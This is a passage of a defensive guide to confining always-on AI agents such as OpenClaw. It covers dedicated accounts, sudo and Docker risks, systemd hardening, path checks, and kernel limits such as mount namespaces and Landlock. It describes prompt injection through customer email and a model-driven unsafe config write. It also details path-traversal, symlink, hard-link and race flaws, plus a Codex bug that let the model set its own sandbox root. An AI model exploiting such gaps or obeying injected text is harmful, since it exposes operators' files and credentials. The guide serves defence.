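# Running always-on AI agents with least privilege: user accounts, directory limits, protected configuration, token revocation and shutdown

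## What is an always-on AI agent, and what can it reach by default?

An always-on AI agent is a program that runs continuously on a computer, reads messages and files as they arrive, and acts on them by running commands, editing documents and calling other services. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, chooses the actions, and ordinary software carries them out. Together they make up the agent service. The machine it runs on is its host, and its operator is the person or team that installs it, configures it and can stop it. Because the agent works unattended, the operator has to give it standing access to files and accounts in advance, and any mistake or abuse can affect whatever that access covers.

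### One message, from the mailbox to the host

An assistant might read a team's shared mailbox and write reports into one folder. When a customer emails to complain about a late delivery, the service fetches the email. A component called the prompt builder then combines the email's text with the operator's standing instructions, notes from earlier work and the results of earlier actions. The model receives all of this as one long text. Its reply may include a tool call, which is a structured request to do something specific, such as read a particular file or run a particular command. A parser extracts the request, a dispatcher picks the code that performs it, and a permission check may refuse it. If the request passes, a process on the host opens the file or runs the command. The result goes back to the model, which produces the next call, and this repeats until the assistant finishes the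 report.

*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces this chain of components for agents that people install on their own machines. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes the same loop more generally, as a model that acts for a user by repeatedly calling tools.

The operating system is involved only at the last step, when a process makes a request. It looks up the user account the process belongs to and checks what that account may do. The request doesn't include the email that led to it, so the operating system handles a request for a file the same way whether the model was acting on a stranger's email or the operator's instructions.

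### What OpenClaw can reach

OpenClaw is an open-source agent service that people install on a laptop or server and talk to through chat applications. OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture* describes the gateway, its central component, as a single long-lived process that holds all connections to WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack and similar channels.

The gateway keeps its records in a state folder, by default a hidden directory named `.openclaw` in the home directory of the account that runs it. OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* advises operators to assume that anything in this folder may hold secrets. According to its inventory, the main configuration file may include tokens, and a subfolder holds the WhatsApp login. One database contains the access tokens that the gateway presents with each request to an outside service, along with longer-lasting refresh tokens that it exchanges for new access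 tokens. Each agent also has its own database, which holds its model provider credentials and conversation transcripts. An earlier edition of OpenClaw's security guide placed the model credentials in a JSON text file. They are now in a database, but any process under the same account can still open it.

The agent's workspace, the folder where it is meant to read and write, is inside the state folder by default. Relative file names lead into the workspace, but OpenClaw's *Where things live on disk* calls it "not a hard sandbox" because absolute ones can lead elsewhere on the host unless the operator has turned on sandboxing. OpenClaw recommends file permissions that let only the owning account read the state folder. These keep out other users of the machine, but they don't stop commands the agent runs on the host from reading the folder, because those commands run as the owner.

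By default, the agent may also run commands. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* states that commands on the host need no approval when there is a single trusted operator, and it describes this as an intentional choice for convenience rather than a vulnerability. An operator can choose a stricter mode from OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, which lists modes that block all host commands, allow only those on a list, or ask a person about any command not on the list. Always-on services tend towards permissive settings because a command that needs approval is refused by default when no approval screen is reachable, so an agent running overnight stops when it reaches an unlisted command. Once approved, a command can change any files the account's permissions allow.

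The defaults for who may contact the agent are much stricter. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, an ordinary installation accepts connections only from the machine itself, most chat channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code instead of processing the message, and groups must be on an allowlist. Container images, however, listen on an exposed network address by default.

These sender checks give the mailbox assistant limited protection because they control only who may give the agent orders. A customer doesn't need that permission for their email to reach the model as material to read. OpenClaw accepts sharing an agent within a company if all its users belong to the same circle of trust, but a mailbox open to outside mail only loosely fits that condition. The project also leaves this risk with the operator. It closes bug reports that show only prompt injection (text in a message,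 page or file that the model wrongly treats as an instruction) unless the attack also gets past an access policy, a login or a sandbox.

These settings change between releases, sometimes becoming stricter and sometimes looser. Since release v2026.8.1, each session can run as read-only, guarded, workspace or full access, but OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* notes that existing sessions without a mode keep their previous setting, so upgrading doesn't by itself restrict them further. A newer edition of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* adds that some full-access sessions can skip the host's approval check entirely. OpenClaw's release notes also report that agents with session tools can now read and search other agents' conversations, including those of other users, if the operator has left the setting blank. For coding agents, OpenClaw's *Permission modes* recommends a stricter mode than the no-approval default.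 Operators therefore have to check the policy in force on the host, because they can't infer it from the installation date or the recommended setting.

### How this differs from an ordinary server program

A web shop also runs all night and takes text from strangers, but its programmers decided in advance what it can do with that text: look up a product, store an address, or charge a card. An administrator can therefore read the code, work out which files and services the shop needs, and give it access to those.

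An agent service has no fixed list of permissions it needs, because the permissions depend on the task. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a browser agent that a user asks to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The agent needs only to open one page and write in one comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent needs different permissions, but its context now contains text that other people wrote on the page. Wiping the context before setting new permissions would be safe, but the agent would lose what it had learned. Christodorescu and colleagues consider how to update the permissions securely an open research problem.

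The operator also cannot just forbid the model to follow instructions it finds while working. An agent learns to use a tool by reading its documentation, and it may rightly read a second issue because the first one refers to it. The same flexibility lets an attacker redirect it with a hostile paragraph. Training makes that less likely but does not rule it out. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that if a guard refuses correctly 99 per cent of the time, an attacker can search for the remaining 1 per cent.

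OpenClaw's memory includes workspace files that it feeds back into the model's context, and the OpenClaw project suggests asking the agent to write lasting preferences into them. If a sentence from an email ends up in one of these files, it can affect what the agent does days later, when people may not connect the two. The service also never logs off, so its credentials remain usable when nobody is watching.

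### Three causes of harm and one limit

Suppose the mailbox assistant's host also holds a salary file, and the assistant copies it into a report. An email may have contained a hidden instruction to do so. The model may have misread an innocent request for "the latest figures". Or the model may have given the right file name, but a software bug turned it into the wrong path. An investigator would want to know which of these happened, because each calls for a different repair.

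A file permission works without that knowledge. In all three cases, a process tries to open the salary file, and the operating system blocks it if the process's account has no right to read the file. A filter that looks for hostile text can address only the first case, and a better model helps with the first two at most.

The limit protects only what lies outside it, though. The assistant must read the mailbox and write to the reports folder, so a hostile email can still cause it to write a false report or include other people's correspondence in one. The limit must also be enforced where the faulty component cannot bypass it. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a sandbox that confines commands correctly while the dispatcher, which runs outside it, resolves a tool's path to somewhere else on the host.

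### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder named the rule behind such limits "least privilege" in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Under it, every program and every user should work with the smallest set of permissions that the job requires. Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. That reason holds even without an attacker, so the rule suits a program whose failures are so hard to tell apart.

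For a general assistant that may get any request at all, "the job" has no clear edge, as the GitLab example shows. The mailbox assistant is easier, because its operator can write the job down and compare it with what an unsandboxed OpenClaw installation permits:

| Resource | What the mailbox job needs | What the default permits |
|---|---|---|
| Team mailbox | Reading | Whatever the mailbox credential permits |
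| Reports folder | Writing | Whatever the account can do there |
| Other files on the host | None | Everything the account can read or change |
| Stored credentials | Use by the service's own code | Reading by any command the agent runs |
| Host commands | None, if a file tool writes the reports | Any command, without approval |
| Other agents' conversations | None | Reading and searching, given session tools |

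Norm Hardy described a related problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). On a commercial time-sharing system, a compiler (a program that translates source code) had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. The same directory held the system's billing records. Users could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the records. The compiler, the deputy of the title, had authority from two sources and no way to indicate which it was using when it opened the file.

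Each time an agent service reads an email, it is in the same position as the compiler. The sender cannot open files on the host, but the agent can, and the email may determine which file it opens. OpenClaw warns that everyone who can message an agent with tools shares that agent's authority. Hardy's remedy was to make the user supply permission to use a file along with its name, so that the compiler would use the user's permission for the user's file. That is harder to do here, because the operator's instructions and the stranger's email reach the model in one stream of text, and the resulting tool call does not show which of them led to it. Least privilege does not prevent this confusion, but it reduces the authority that a confused agent can misuse.

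### What the source-code audit found

The third cause of harm is software bugs. Zhang and colleagues collected all 602 security advisories (public notices of flaws) that the OpenClaw project published between 31 January and 15 May 2026, or nearly six a day. They dropped 130 because they could not recover the code change that fixed the flaw, and 26 because the affected files contained no JavaScript or TypeScript, the languages their tools could scan. Of the remaining 446, 12 were critical, 134 high, 250 medium and 50 low in severity.

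The largest group, with 77 advisories, involved ways to bypass an authorisation check. Another 31 involved file paths that led outside the intended folder, 30 involved outside text becoming part of a command, and 15 involved links that redirected a file operation. These faults are familiar in ordinary software, but they matter more in an agent service because the surrounding process can already run commands and read stored credentials. One advisory in OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source software, reports that a manipulated model could save unsafe changes to the service's own settings (*OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes*).

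The count of 602 advisories does not show how OpenClaw compares with its rivals, because a popular project under close inspection publishes more advisories than a neglected one, and Zhang and colleagues tested no other agent. The count also leaves out undiscovered flaws, which are hard to find by scanning the code. The researchers wrote agent-specific rules for two scanners. With these rules, one scanner pointed to the right file for 66.8 per cent of later advisories and the other for 75.1 per cent, compared with 21.7 and 13.8 per cent with their standard rules. But on the live code the two scanners produced more than 7,000 findings between them, and only 6 of the 50 that the researchers inspected matched the fault that the rule described.

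Zhang and colleagues' best-known claim is that every stage between message and action runs with the same host privileges, so the agent has no internal boundary to contain a fault in any one component. They give this as background on the design and did not measure it. It agrees with OpenClaw's own description of the gateway as a single zone of trust, although optional sandboxing can confine the tools. A flaw in the message parser or the log writer can therefore be as useful to an attacker as one in the command runner, since all of them have the full privileges of the user who started the program.

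## Which user account should the agent run under?

An agent service should run under a dedicated account, an unprivileged user that exists only to run that service. The two common alternatives are the administrator account (root) and the operator's everyday login. Commands that the agent launches normally inherit the service's account, so this choice determines what the agent can access in almost everything it does on the host.

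### How Linux decides whether a process may open a file

Linux identifies accounts by number. Every process carries a user ID and one or more group IDs, and every file has one owner and one group. Suppose the mailbox assistant runs as an account called `mailagent`, on a host whose operator is Dana, and tries to open the salary file at `/home/dana/finance/salaries.csv`. According to the Linux manual pages' *path_resolution(7)*, the kernel, the core of the operating system, works along the path from left to right:

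1. It starts at the top directory, `/`, and looks up `home`, then `dana`, then `finance`. The process needs search permission on each directory along the way. If Dana's home directory admits only Dana, the attempt ends there with "Permission denied", and the permissions on the salary file never come into play.
2. If the process gets through every directory, the kernel compares its user ID with the file's owner. If they match, the owner's three permission bits apply: read, write and execute.
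3. If they don't match, the kernel compares the process's groups with the file's group, and a match brings the group's three bits into force.
4. In all other cases, the bits for everyone else apply.

Only one set of permission bits applies to each account, so the owner of a file cannot read it if the owner bits lack read permission, even if everyone else can. But the owner can change the bits at any time, so marking a file read-only does not protect it from an agent whose account owns it.

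A symbolic link (a file that points to another path) does not bypass these checks, because the kernel follows the link and applies the same tests to the target file and its directories. Links can more easily bypass path checks inside the agent software, as the OpenClaw advisories on links and misdirected paths showed.

According to Rocky Linux's *Systemd Units Hardening*, new files can usually be read by everyone but written only by their owner. If Dana's home directory lets other users in, `mailagent` can therefore read many of her documents without special permission. She should close the directory to other users before she relies on a separate account.

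Root, which has user ID 0, is the exception to these rules. Since version 2.2, Linux has split root's power into units called capabilities, which an administrator can grant or remove one at a time. The Linux manual page *capabilities(7)* describes the two that matter most for files. `CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE` lets a process skip the read, write and execute checks, and `CAP_DAC_READ_SEARCH` lets it skip the checks on reading files and searching directories. A process that runs as root normally has both.

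Rocky Linux's guide uses the Apache web server as an example. In a fresh installation, the main process ran as root with all 41 capabilities. A systemd tool that scores a service's exposure out of 10, with 10 the worst, gave it 9.2. Cutting the capabilities to three while still running the process as root lowered the score to 7.1. Running it under its own account, where it needed only the capability to listen on port 80, lowered the score to 6.5.

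That last step, moving the agent off root, matters more than the 0.6-point change in the score suggests. Root owns the system's configuration files, so a root process can change them through ordinary owner permissions even without `CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE`. Only running the agent under a different account removes that access. Red Hat explains that the score counts which restrictions a service uses but doesn't account for which ones matter for that service.

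### Root, the operator's login and a dedicated account

The table shows what the mailbox assistant's commands could do under each account without a sandbox. The last column assumes that Dana has closed her home directory and that the dedicated account has no extra rights.

| Action | Root | Dana's own login | Dedicated account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read Dana's SSH keys, which log her in to other machines | Yes | Yes | No |
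| Read Dana's browser profiles | Yes | Yes | No |
| Read other users' files | Yes | Only those open to everyone or to a shared group | Only those open to everyone or to a shared group |
| Change system files | Yes | Only through sudo or a similar route | No |
| Install a service | Yes, for the whole machine | Yes, one that runs as Dana | At most one that runs as the same dedicated account |
| Read the credentials the agent service stores | Yes | Yes | Yes |

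As the bottom row shows, a dedicated account protects Dana's secrets from the agent, but the commands the agent runs can still read the agent's own secrets.

### Why "non-root" can mean very little

Netclaw's *systemd Service*, the installation page of another agent service, describes its setup as "no sudo, no root, just your own account". This protects the operating system, but on a machine with one main user, most of what an attacker wants belongs to that user. Dana can reinstall Linux in an afternoon, but she can't take back private correspondence once someone has copied it, and a stolen SSH key may give access to servers where she is the administrator.

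OpenClaw's sandbox blocks attempts to mount eight credential locations from the operator's home directory, including those for SSH, AWS, Docker and GnuPG. An unsandboxed agent that runs as the operator can read all eight. OpenClaw also warns that an agent connected to a person's existing Chrome session can act as that person on any site where the profile is logged in.

An operator can easily miss that a non-root account may still be able to run commands as root. In a third-party guide from ClawKit, the example service starts at boot and runs under the account set by `User=ubuntu`, which readers on Amazon Linux are told to change to `ec2-user`. Administrators use these accounts to log in to rented cloud servers, and the standard server images usually let the accounts run any command as root without a password. IT-Huset's *Phase 6 — Deployment*, another community guide, instead recommends running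 the gateway as a separate `openclaw` user with sandboxed tools.

It can be reasonable to run the agent under the operator's own login. A personal assistant that sorts Dana's documents needs access to them, and under a separate account she would have to share each folder with it. Running the agent as Dana also fits OpenClaw's assumption of a single trusted operator. However, that trust doesn't extend to the strangers who write to her.

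The mailbox assistant needs only one folder, so the extra work is small. Dana can create a group that contains herself and `mailagent`, assign the reports folder to that group, and leave everything else closed. A second agent should get its own account, since two services under one account can read each other's credentials. OpenClaw similarly recommends a separate operating-system user, host or rented server for each group of people who trust one another.

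Linux can also create a temporary account each time a service starts, through systemd's `DynamicUser=` setting. Red Hat recommends a permanent account where folder permissions have to refer to the user by name, as they do for the shared reports folder.

### How privilege comes back

A dedicated account starts with few rights, but routine administration tends to add more, most obviously through sudo, which lets listed users run chosen commands as root. An unattended agent can only use sudo rules that require no password, and operators often write such rules so that the agent can restart a service or install a package. Even a rule for a single command can give the agent full root access if that command can start other programs or write to a file the agent chooses.

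Sudo relies on setuid, a setting on a program file that makes Linux run the program with the identity of the file's owner, whoever starts it. Password changes also rely on setuid, because an ordinary user has to update a file that only root may write. A programming error in any setuid program owned by root can give root's powers to any account on the machine, including `mailagent`.

Membership of the `docker` group is a less obvious risk because it is close to root access. Docker runs programs in containers, and its background process normally runs as root. Members of the group can tell that process to start a container with any host folder attached. OpenClaw blocks its agents' sandboxes from accessing the Docker socket, the file through which programs send these commands.

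When an operator runs OpenClaw in Docker and turns on sandboxing for the agent's tools, OpenClaw's setup script attaches the Docker socket to the gateway's container so that the gateway can start the sandboxes. The sandboxes further confine the agent's commands, but the socket gives the gateway, which reads every incoming message, control over Docker on the host. Rootless Docker reduces the damage that control could do, because Docker's background process runs as an ordinary user.

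Linux capabilities can give an agent some of root's privileges even when it runs under a non-root account. An administrator might grant `CAP_DAC_READ_SEARCH` so that the agent can make backups, but this capability also lets it read every file on the host. `CAP_SETUID` lets a process switch to any user, and `CAP_SYS_PTRACE` lets it inspect the memory of other users' processes. `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` covers so many operations that the Linux manual pages call it "the new root".

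An administrator can also attach capabilities to a program file, which gives them to every user who may run the program. This is especially risky for an interpreter such as Node.js, which runs OpenClaw, because every script that anyone runs with the interpreter also gets those capabilities.

Finally, processes running under the same account can open the same files and can usually read each other's environment variables, where keys are often stored. On many systems they can also inspect each other's memory. Command lines are often visible even to other accounts. ArchWiki's *systemd/Sandboxing* notes that `/proc`, the directory where Linux shows running processes, is usually unrestricted by default, so any user can see a password passed as part of a command.

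### What NoNewPrivileges stops

Linux's "no new privileges" flag, available since Linux 3.5, closes some of these routes. Normally, a process can start a program that has privileges the process itself lacks, which is how setuid files and file capabilities work. The flag prevents this, as the Linux kernel documentation's *No New Privileges Flag* explains. Once a process sets the flag, every program it starts inherits it, and nothing can clear it. An agent under the flag can still launch sudo, but sudo doesn't become root, so it fails.

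In a systemd service, the operator can stop the agent from gaining new privileges by setting `NoNewPrivileges=yes`. ArchWiki rates the setting's effect as high and its risk of breaking something as low. OpenClaw's standard Docker configuration applies the equivalent option to the gateway and removes two networking capabilities.

The flag doesn't remove privileges that a process already holds. A service that starts as root remains root, and one with `CAP_SETUID` can still switch users, because switching doesn't require starting a new program. A process can also receive an already open file from another process. The flag also doesn't restrict requests to programs that run without it, so an agent in the `docker` group can still send commands to Docker's root process.

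According to the Linux kernel documentation, the flag's main benefit depends on setting it for everything that runs under the user ID. An operator's own login can't really meet that condition, because Dana needs sudo in her terminal and so has to run those sessions without the flag. If the agent runs as Dana, it can change the files that her terminal reads at startup, and those changes will take effect in a session without the flag. `mailagent` has no terminal sessions, so the operator can set the flag for every process it runs.

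### Root inside a container

A container is a set of processes that share the host's kernel but have their own file tree. Docker creates it from an image, and the Dockerfile used to build that image can name an account in a `USER` line. Without that line, the processes run as the user specified by the base image. For many base images that is root, partly because building an image usually involves installing packages, which requires root. Whoever writes the Dockerfile has to remember to switch to another account afterwards.

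GitLab Advisory Database's *GHSA-w7j5-j98m-w679* (2026) reports that three Dockerfiles for OpenClaw's tests had no `USER` line, so everything in those containers ran as root. A fourth used an ordinary account that could run sudo without a password. The advisory rates the flaw's severity 8.8 out of 10. OpenClaw fixed it in version 2026.2.21 by creating a user and switching to it, which takes two lines in each Dockerfile.

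The score overstates the danger to most operators. The demonstration started a container and printed its user ID but did not break out of the container, and the affected files were for tests. The GitLab Advisory Database lists accidental deployment as a risk because the test images share a base with the production image. It is more worrying that, until 8 February 2026, the two images for the agent's sandbox also lacked a `USER` line, since the sandbox is where OpenClaw runs commands that are meant to be confined.

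The risk of running as root inside a container depends on whether the container has its own user namespace, a kernel feature that maps user IDs in the container to user IDs on the host. Without this mapping, root in the container (user ID 0) is also user ID 0 on the host. Docker withholds many capabilities and shows the container only its own files, so root in the container can't normally open Dana's documents. But it has root's ownership rights over any host folder the operator attaches, and a process that escapes through a kernel flaw arrives on the host as root. With a user namespace, ID 0 in the container might map to ID 100000 on the host, an account that owns nothing of value.

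The same translation of user IDs matters for containers that don't run as root. OpenClaw's production image runs as the user `node` (ID 1000), and host folders attached to it must belong to ID 1000. Many Linux distributions assign that ID to the first person with an account on the machine. If that person is Dana and the container has no user namespace, the host's kernel treats `node` and Dana as the same user. The container still hides her home directory, but a process that escapes the container will have her access. Rootless Docker has a similar problem, because root inside the container usually corresponds to the user who started Docker. That user should therefore be a dedicated account as well.

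### User units and system units

On most Linux systems, a program called systemd starts and supervises services, reading each one's settings from a text file called a unit. The main systemd process handles system units. It runs as root and can start a service under whatever account the unit's `User=` line names. A separate systemd process handles each user's own units. It runs under that user's account, and so does every service it starts.

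OpenClaw recommends a system service for shared or always-on servers, but its installer creates a user unit by default, so an operator who follows the quick installation gets an agent that runs under their own login. The published unit defines how the agent starts, restarts and stops, but contains no security restrictions. A user's services normally stop when the user logs out, so OpenClaw Lab's *Gateway Runbook* includes a command that keeps them running.

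User units are also harder to restrict. Hiding `/home` from a service, for example, means giving it a different view of the file tree, which normally requires root privileges. Red Hat calls it a paradox that a program needs privileges to take privileges away. Ordinary users lack this power for good reason. In an example from the kernel documentation, a user who could change the top directory for a setuid program could make it read a forged `/etc/passwd`, the file that lists the machine's accounts.

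System units with a `User=` line can be properly hardened, and current versions of systemd also support at least one hardening setting in user units. ArchWiki's claim that user units can't be properly hardened is therefore slightly too absolute. The setting uses a disk image as the service's file tree and, according to the manual published by Arch Linux, works in user units by adding a user namespace. This requires a kernel that lets ordinary users create such namespaces, which some systems forbid.

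Even with that support, a user unit cannot move the service to another account. Its file also sits in the operator's home directory, so an agent running as the operator can remove any restriction in it, and the change takes effect when the service restarts. A system unit belongs to root, so `mailagent` can't rewrite it. The complete service file for the mailbox assistant is in the section on directory limits, because it also depends on which folders the assistant uses.

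### The equivalents on macOS and Windows

macOS uses the same Unix file permissions for owner, group and everyone else. OpenClaw installs itself there as a LaunchAgent, which runs in the installing user's login session, much like a user unit. The counterpart of a system unit is a LaunchDaemon whose `UserName` entry names a dedicated account. A daemon has no desktop session, so features that depend on the operator's own apps may stop working.

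Windows attaches an access control list to each file and compares it with the user and groups of the process. The closest equivalents to root are the LocalSystem account and membership in the Administrators group. A scheduled task that starts when the operator logs on usually runs as the operator. A Windows service can instead run under a virtual account, which Windows manages for that service alone.

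### Leaving privileged work to a small helper

Some agents occasionally need to perform a privileged operation. For instance, the mailbox assistant might have to restart the mail-fetching program when it hangs. Running the whole service as root or giving it a broad sudo rule would allow the restart, but would also give root's powers to the code that reads strangers' email.

*Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) describes an alternative called privilege separation, in which different parts of one program run with different privileges. The paper applies it to OpenSSH, which lets people log in to a machine over a network. The OpenSSH server needs root's powers to start a session for whichever user logs in, but it also has to process data from anyone who connects, before verifying who they are.

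Their version divides the work between two processes. An unprivileged process handles the network data, and a privileged one, the monitor, performs the few operations that need root and decides whether a login has succeeded. According to the OpenSSH notes that ship with DragonFly BSD, the unprivileged process runs as a user called `sshd` and is confined to the directory `/var/empty` until the login is complete. An attacker who takes over the network code during that time has access to almost nothing, and still has to get a request past the monitor to do anything that needs root.

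Provos and colleagues report that the design prevents known security flaws in earlier versions of OpenSSH, including some that nobody had discovered when they built it. Those undiscovered flaws are the stronger evidence, because the designers could not have tailored the design to them. However, the report comes from the designers themselves, and it concerns a single program whose privileged operations were few and known in advance, which is not true of a general-purpose agent.

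For the mailbox assistant, Dana can write a small root service that accepts one request, "restart the mail fetcher", and takes no file names or other input from the caller. A hostile email could then cause needless restarts, but it couldn't redirect the service to another file, as the user in Hardy's account did with the compiler. The protection depends on keeping the list of requests that narrow. A service that installs any package the agent names would give the agent root access again, because packages can run their own scripts as root during installation.

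## How can the agent be limited to one directory?

An operator can limit an agent service to one directory by having the operating system block the service and every command it starts from accessing anything else. Operators often rely instead on setting the service's working directory and turning on a path check in the agent's own file tools, but both measures are weaker.

### What a working directory does

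A working directory is the folder from which a process resolves relative file names. Suppose Dana keeps the mailbox assistant's reports in `/srv/agent` and makes that the working directory. The name `june.txt` then refers to `/srv/agent/june.txt`. But `/etc/hostname` still refers to the system's file, and so does `../../etc/hostname`, which goes up two levels first. The process can also change its working directory to any other folder that its account has permission to search.

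In a service file, `WorkingDirectory=/srv/agent` sets the directory where the agent starts, but doesn't confine it there. The agent can still open a file elsewhere if its account has permission. According to the systemd manual, a system service without this line starts in `/`. Adding the line can look like it limits the agent, because reports with relative names then appear in `/srv/agent`.

### Checks in the agent's file tools

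Agents usually read and edit files through file tools, which are functions inside the agent service. A tool can check that a requested path is inside the allowed directory before opening the file. OpenClaw's `tools.fs.workspaceOnly` setting, which is off by default, applies this check to the read, write, edit and patch tools and to images that the service loads into prompts. A narrower setting, on by default, stops the patch tool from writing or deleting files outside the workspace.

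These checks run only when a request goes through a file tool. If Dana turns on `workspaceOnly`, the read tool won't open a file in `/srv/agent-old`. But if the assistant also has an unrestricted shell, the model can run `cat` on the same path, and the kernel will check only the account's permissions, not OpenClaw's setting. This can happen without an attacker, because a model that gets an error from one tool may try another.

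OpenClaw's security audit warns about a similar mismatch, where an operator has denied the tools that change files but left command execution available without a sandbox. The project's hardened baseline denies both. The mailbox assistant doesn't need a shell, so Dana can deny shell access too, and the path check then covers much more of what the assistant can do.

Every tool still has to apply the directory check. GitLab's *GHSA-cfp9-w5v9-3q4h* (2026) describes an OpenClaw image tool that applied it only partly, so the tool could read mounted folders that the other file tools would have blocked.

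### How to check a path correctly

A correct check has to resolve the path, compare it with the allowed folder one component at a time, handle links, and make sure the file it opens is the file it checked. Developers have made mistakes at each step.

The simplest mistake is to compare paths as text. A program that allows any path beginning with `/srv/agent` will also allow `/srv/agent-old/payroll.csv`. Comparing whole components, the names between the slashes, avoids this because `agent` and `agent-old` are different names. Checking for `/srv/agent/`, with a trailing slash, has the same effect as long as the program also accepts the folder itself.

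Anthropic's filesystem server had this flaw in 2025. The server gives models access to local files through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. In an example from Embrace The Red's security blog post *Anthropic Filesystem MCP Server*, a user who allows access to `/mnt/finance/data` also opens `/mnt/finance/data-archived`. GitLab's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) advises users to upgrade to version 2025.7.1, which fixes the flaw.

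Comparing path components is safe only after the program has resolved the path. For example, `/srv/agent/../agent-old/payroll.csv` starts with the correct components, `srv` and `agent`, but leads out of the folder. According to IT-Huset's *Phase 3 — Security*, a community guide, OpenClaw stopped agents from leaving their workspace through `../` in version 2026.2.16.

A program that removes each `..` from the text along with the name before it can still get the wrong path if there are symbolic links. If `/srv/agent/archive` is a link to `/home/dana/finance`, then `/srv/agent/archive/..` looks like `/srv/agent`, but the kernel resolves it to `/home/dana`. The program has to get the real path from the operating system. Anthropic's server also mishandled symbolic links. GitLab's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) reports that links inside an allowed folder could give access to files outside it, and rates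 the flaw 9.6 out of 10. The same release, 2025.7.1, fixed it.

Paths to files that don't exist yet are harder to check because there is nothing at the end of the path to resolve. In OSV's *GHSA-mgrq-9f93-wpp5* (2026), a link inside an OpenClaw workspace pointed to a missing file outside it. The check accepted the path, and the first write created the file there. OpenClaw 2026.2.26 determines where the missing file would be created and checks that location. OSV's *GHSA-qcc4-p59m-p54m* (2026) describes a similar gap in the checks for OpenClaw's sandbox.

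Resolving the path doesn't help with hard links. A hard link is a second name for the same file, with no target path to follow, so a file outside `/srv/agent` can also have a name inside it. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25512 · Npm · Openclaw* (2026) reports that OpenClaw's workspace check accepted such names for both reading and writing. The repaired check uses the file system's count of each file's names to reject any file with more than one. This also blocks harmless hard links, which some package managers create in large numbers. GitLab's *GHSA-3jx4-q2m7-r496* (2026) lists 2026.2.25 as the first fixed version.

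A dedicated account reduces the damage from hard links because Linux stores permissions with the file, not with its name. If only Dana may read her salary file, `mailagent` can't read it under any name. Most Linux distributions also stop users from making hard links to other people's files unless they can already read and write them. Neither protection applies if the agent runs under Dana's own login.

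The last mistake is to check a path and then open it in a separate step. Between the two steps, another process, which an agent with a shell could start itself, can replace the file with a link to something else. According to Corgea's *OpenClaw*, a security company's copy of an advisory, this race could let reads through OpenClaw's OpenShell connection return data from outside the permitted folder. Version 2026.4.22 opens the file first, without following links where the system allows that, then checks where the opened file is and reads from that same open file, so replacing the name afterwards doesn't change what is read.

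Writing files needs its own precautions. Anthropic's repaired server creates a file only if nothing already has that name, according to *CVE 2025 53110*, an analysis by the security company Miggo. To change an existing file, the server writes a temporary copy and renames it over the old one, which replaces any link there instead of following it. This protects the last name in the path, but an attacker who can replace a folder above it may still redirect the write. On Linux 5.6 and later, the `openat2` system call can open a file and refuse any path leading out of a given folder in the same step.

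OpenClaw's hard-link advisory mainly affects operators who had turned on `workspaceOnly`, because without that setting the file tools had no such boundary to bypass. Path checks are still useful, but their repeated repairs are a good reason not to rely on one alone to protect the rest of the disk from an agent that reads strangers' email.

### Limits that the kernel enforces

Linux builds its file tree by mounting file systems at particular folders. A mount namespace gives a group of processes its own version of that tree, and a bind mount makes an existing folder appear somewhere in it, either writable or read-only. For the mailbox assistant, systemd can use them in this order:

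1. As root, it creates a new mount namespace for the service.
2. It covers `/srv` with an empty temporary file system, then bind-mounts the real `/srv/agent` inside it.
3. It makes most of the remaining tree read-only.
4. It switches to the `mailagent` account and starts the assistant.

When the assistant or any command it runs tries to open `/srv/agent-old`, the kernel finds no such folder. The result is the same for a file tool, a shell or a faulty dispatcher, because they all run in the same mount namespace. A process with enough privilege could rearrange the mounts, so the systemd manual recommends also removing the `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` capability or blocking the system calls that change mounts.

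Landlock, part of Linux since version 5.13, restricts what a process may do in the directory tree without changing the tree itself. A program lists the folders it needs and the operations to allow in each, then applies the list to itself. The kernel then refuses those operations everywhere else, for the program and for everything it starts. The program can add restrictions later but can't remove any. Landlock doesn't require root, so it suits agents that a user installs without administrator access. It limits only the operations the program selects, so a list that covers only writing leaves reading unrestricted. Files that were open before the program applied the list also stay usable.

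The macOS equivalent is the built-in sandbox, known as Seatbelt. The `sandbox-exec` command starts a program under a profile, a set of rules that allow or deny operations such as writing below a given folder. The kernel also applies the profile to the program's child processes. Apple has marked `sandbox-exec` as deprecated.

OpenClaw's optional sandbox uses Docker by default and confines the agent's tools but not the gateway. In the default mode, the tools can access a separate sandbox folder but not the agent's workspace. Other modes attach the workspace as read-only or writable. Operators can also allow "elevated" commands, which run outside the sandbox, so the directory limit is only effective if this setting stays off.

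### How a kernel limit can enclose the wrong folder

A kernel limit works only if it is set to the right folder. NVD's *CVE-2025-59532 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, describes a bug in how Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, set that folder. When Codex ran a command, the model could supply a working directory for it. In versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0, Codex could treat that directory as the root of the area where the sandbox allowed writing, even when it lay outside the folder where the user had started the session, so the model could in effect choose where it was allowed to write.

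GitHub rated the flaw 8.6 out of 10. It did not lift the ban on network access, but it let the agent write files and run commands wherever the Codex process had permission. Version 0.39.0 bases the boundary on the folder where the user started the session and checks the resolved path. For an always-on agent, the operator should set the boundary in a file owned by root. If the service uses its starting folder instead, the boundary will cover the whole filesystem when someone starts it in `/`.

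### What Codex, Claude Code and NemoClaw allow

Codex's 2025 releases used Seatbelt on macOS and Landlock on Linux, along with a filter on system calls. In the mode for editing a project, commands could write to the workspace and temporary folders but read almost anything the user could read. Network access was off by default.

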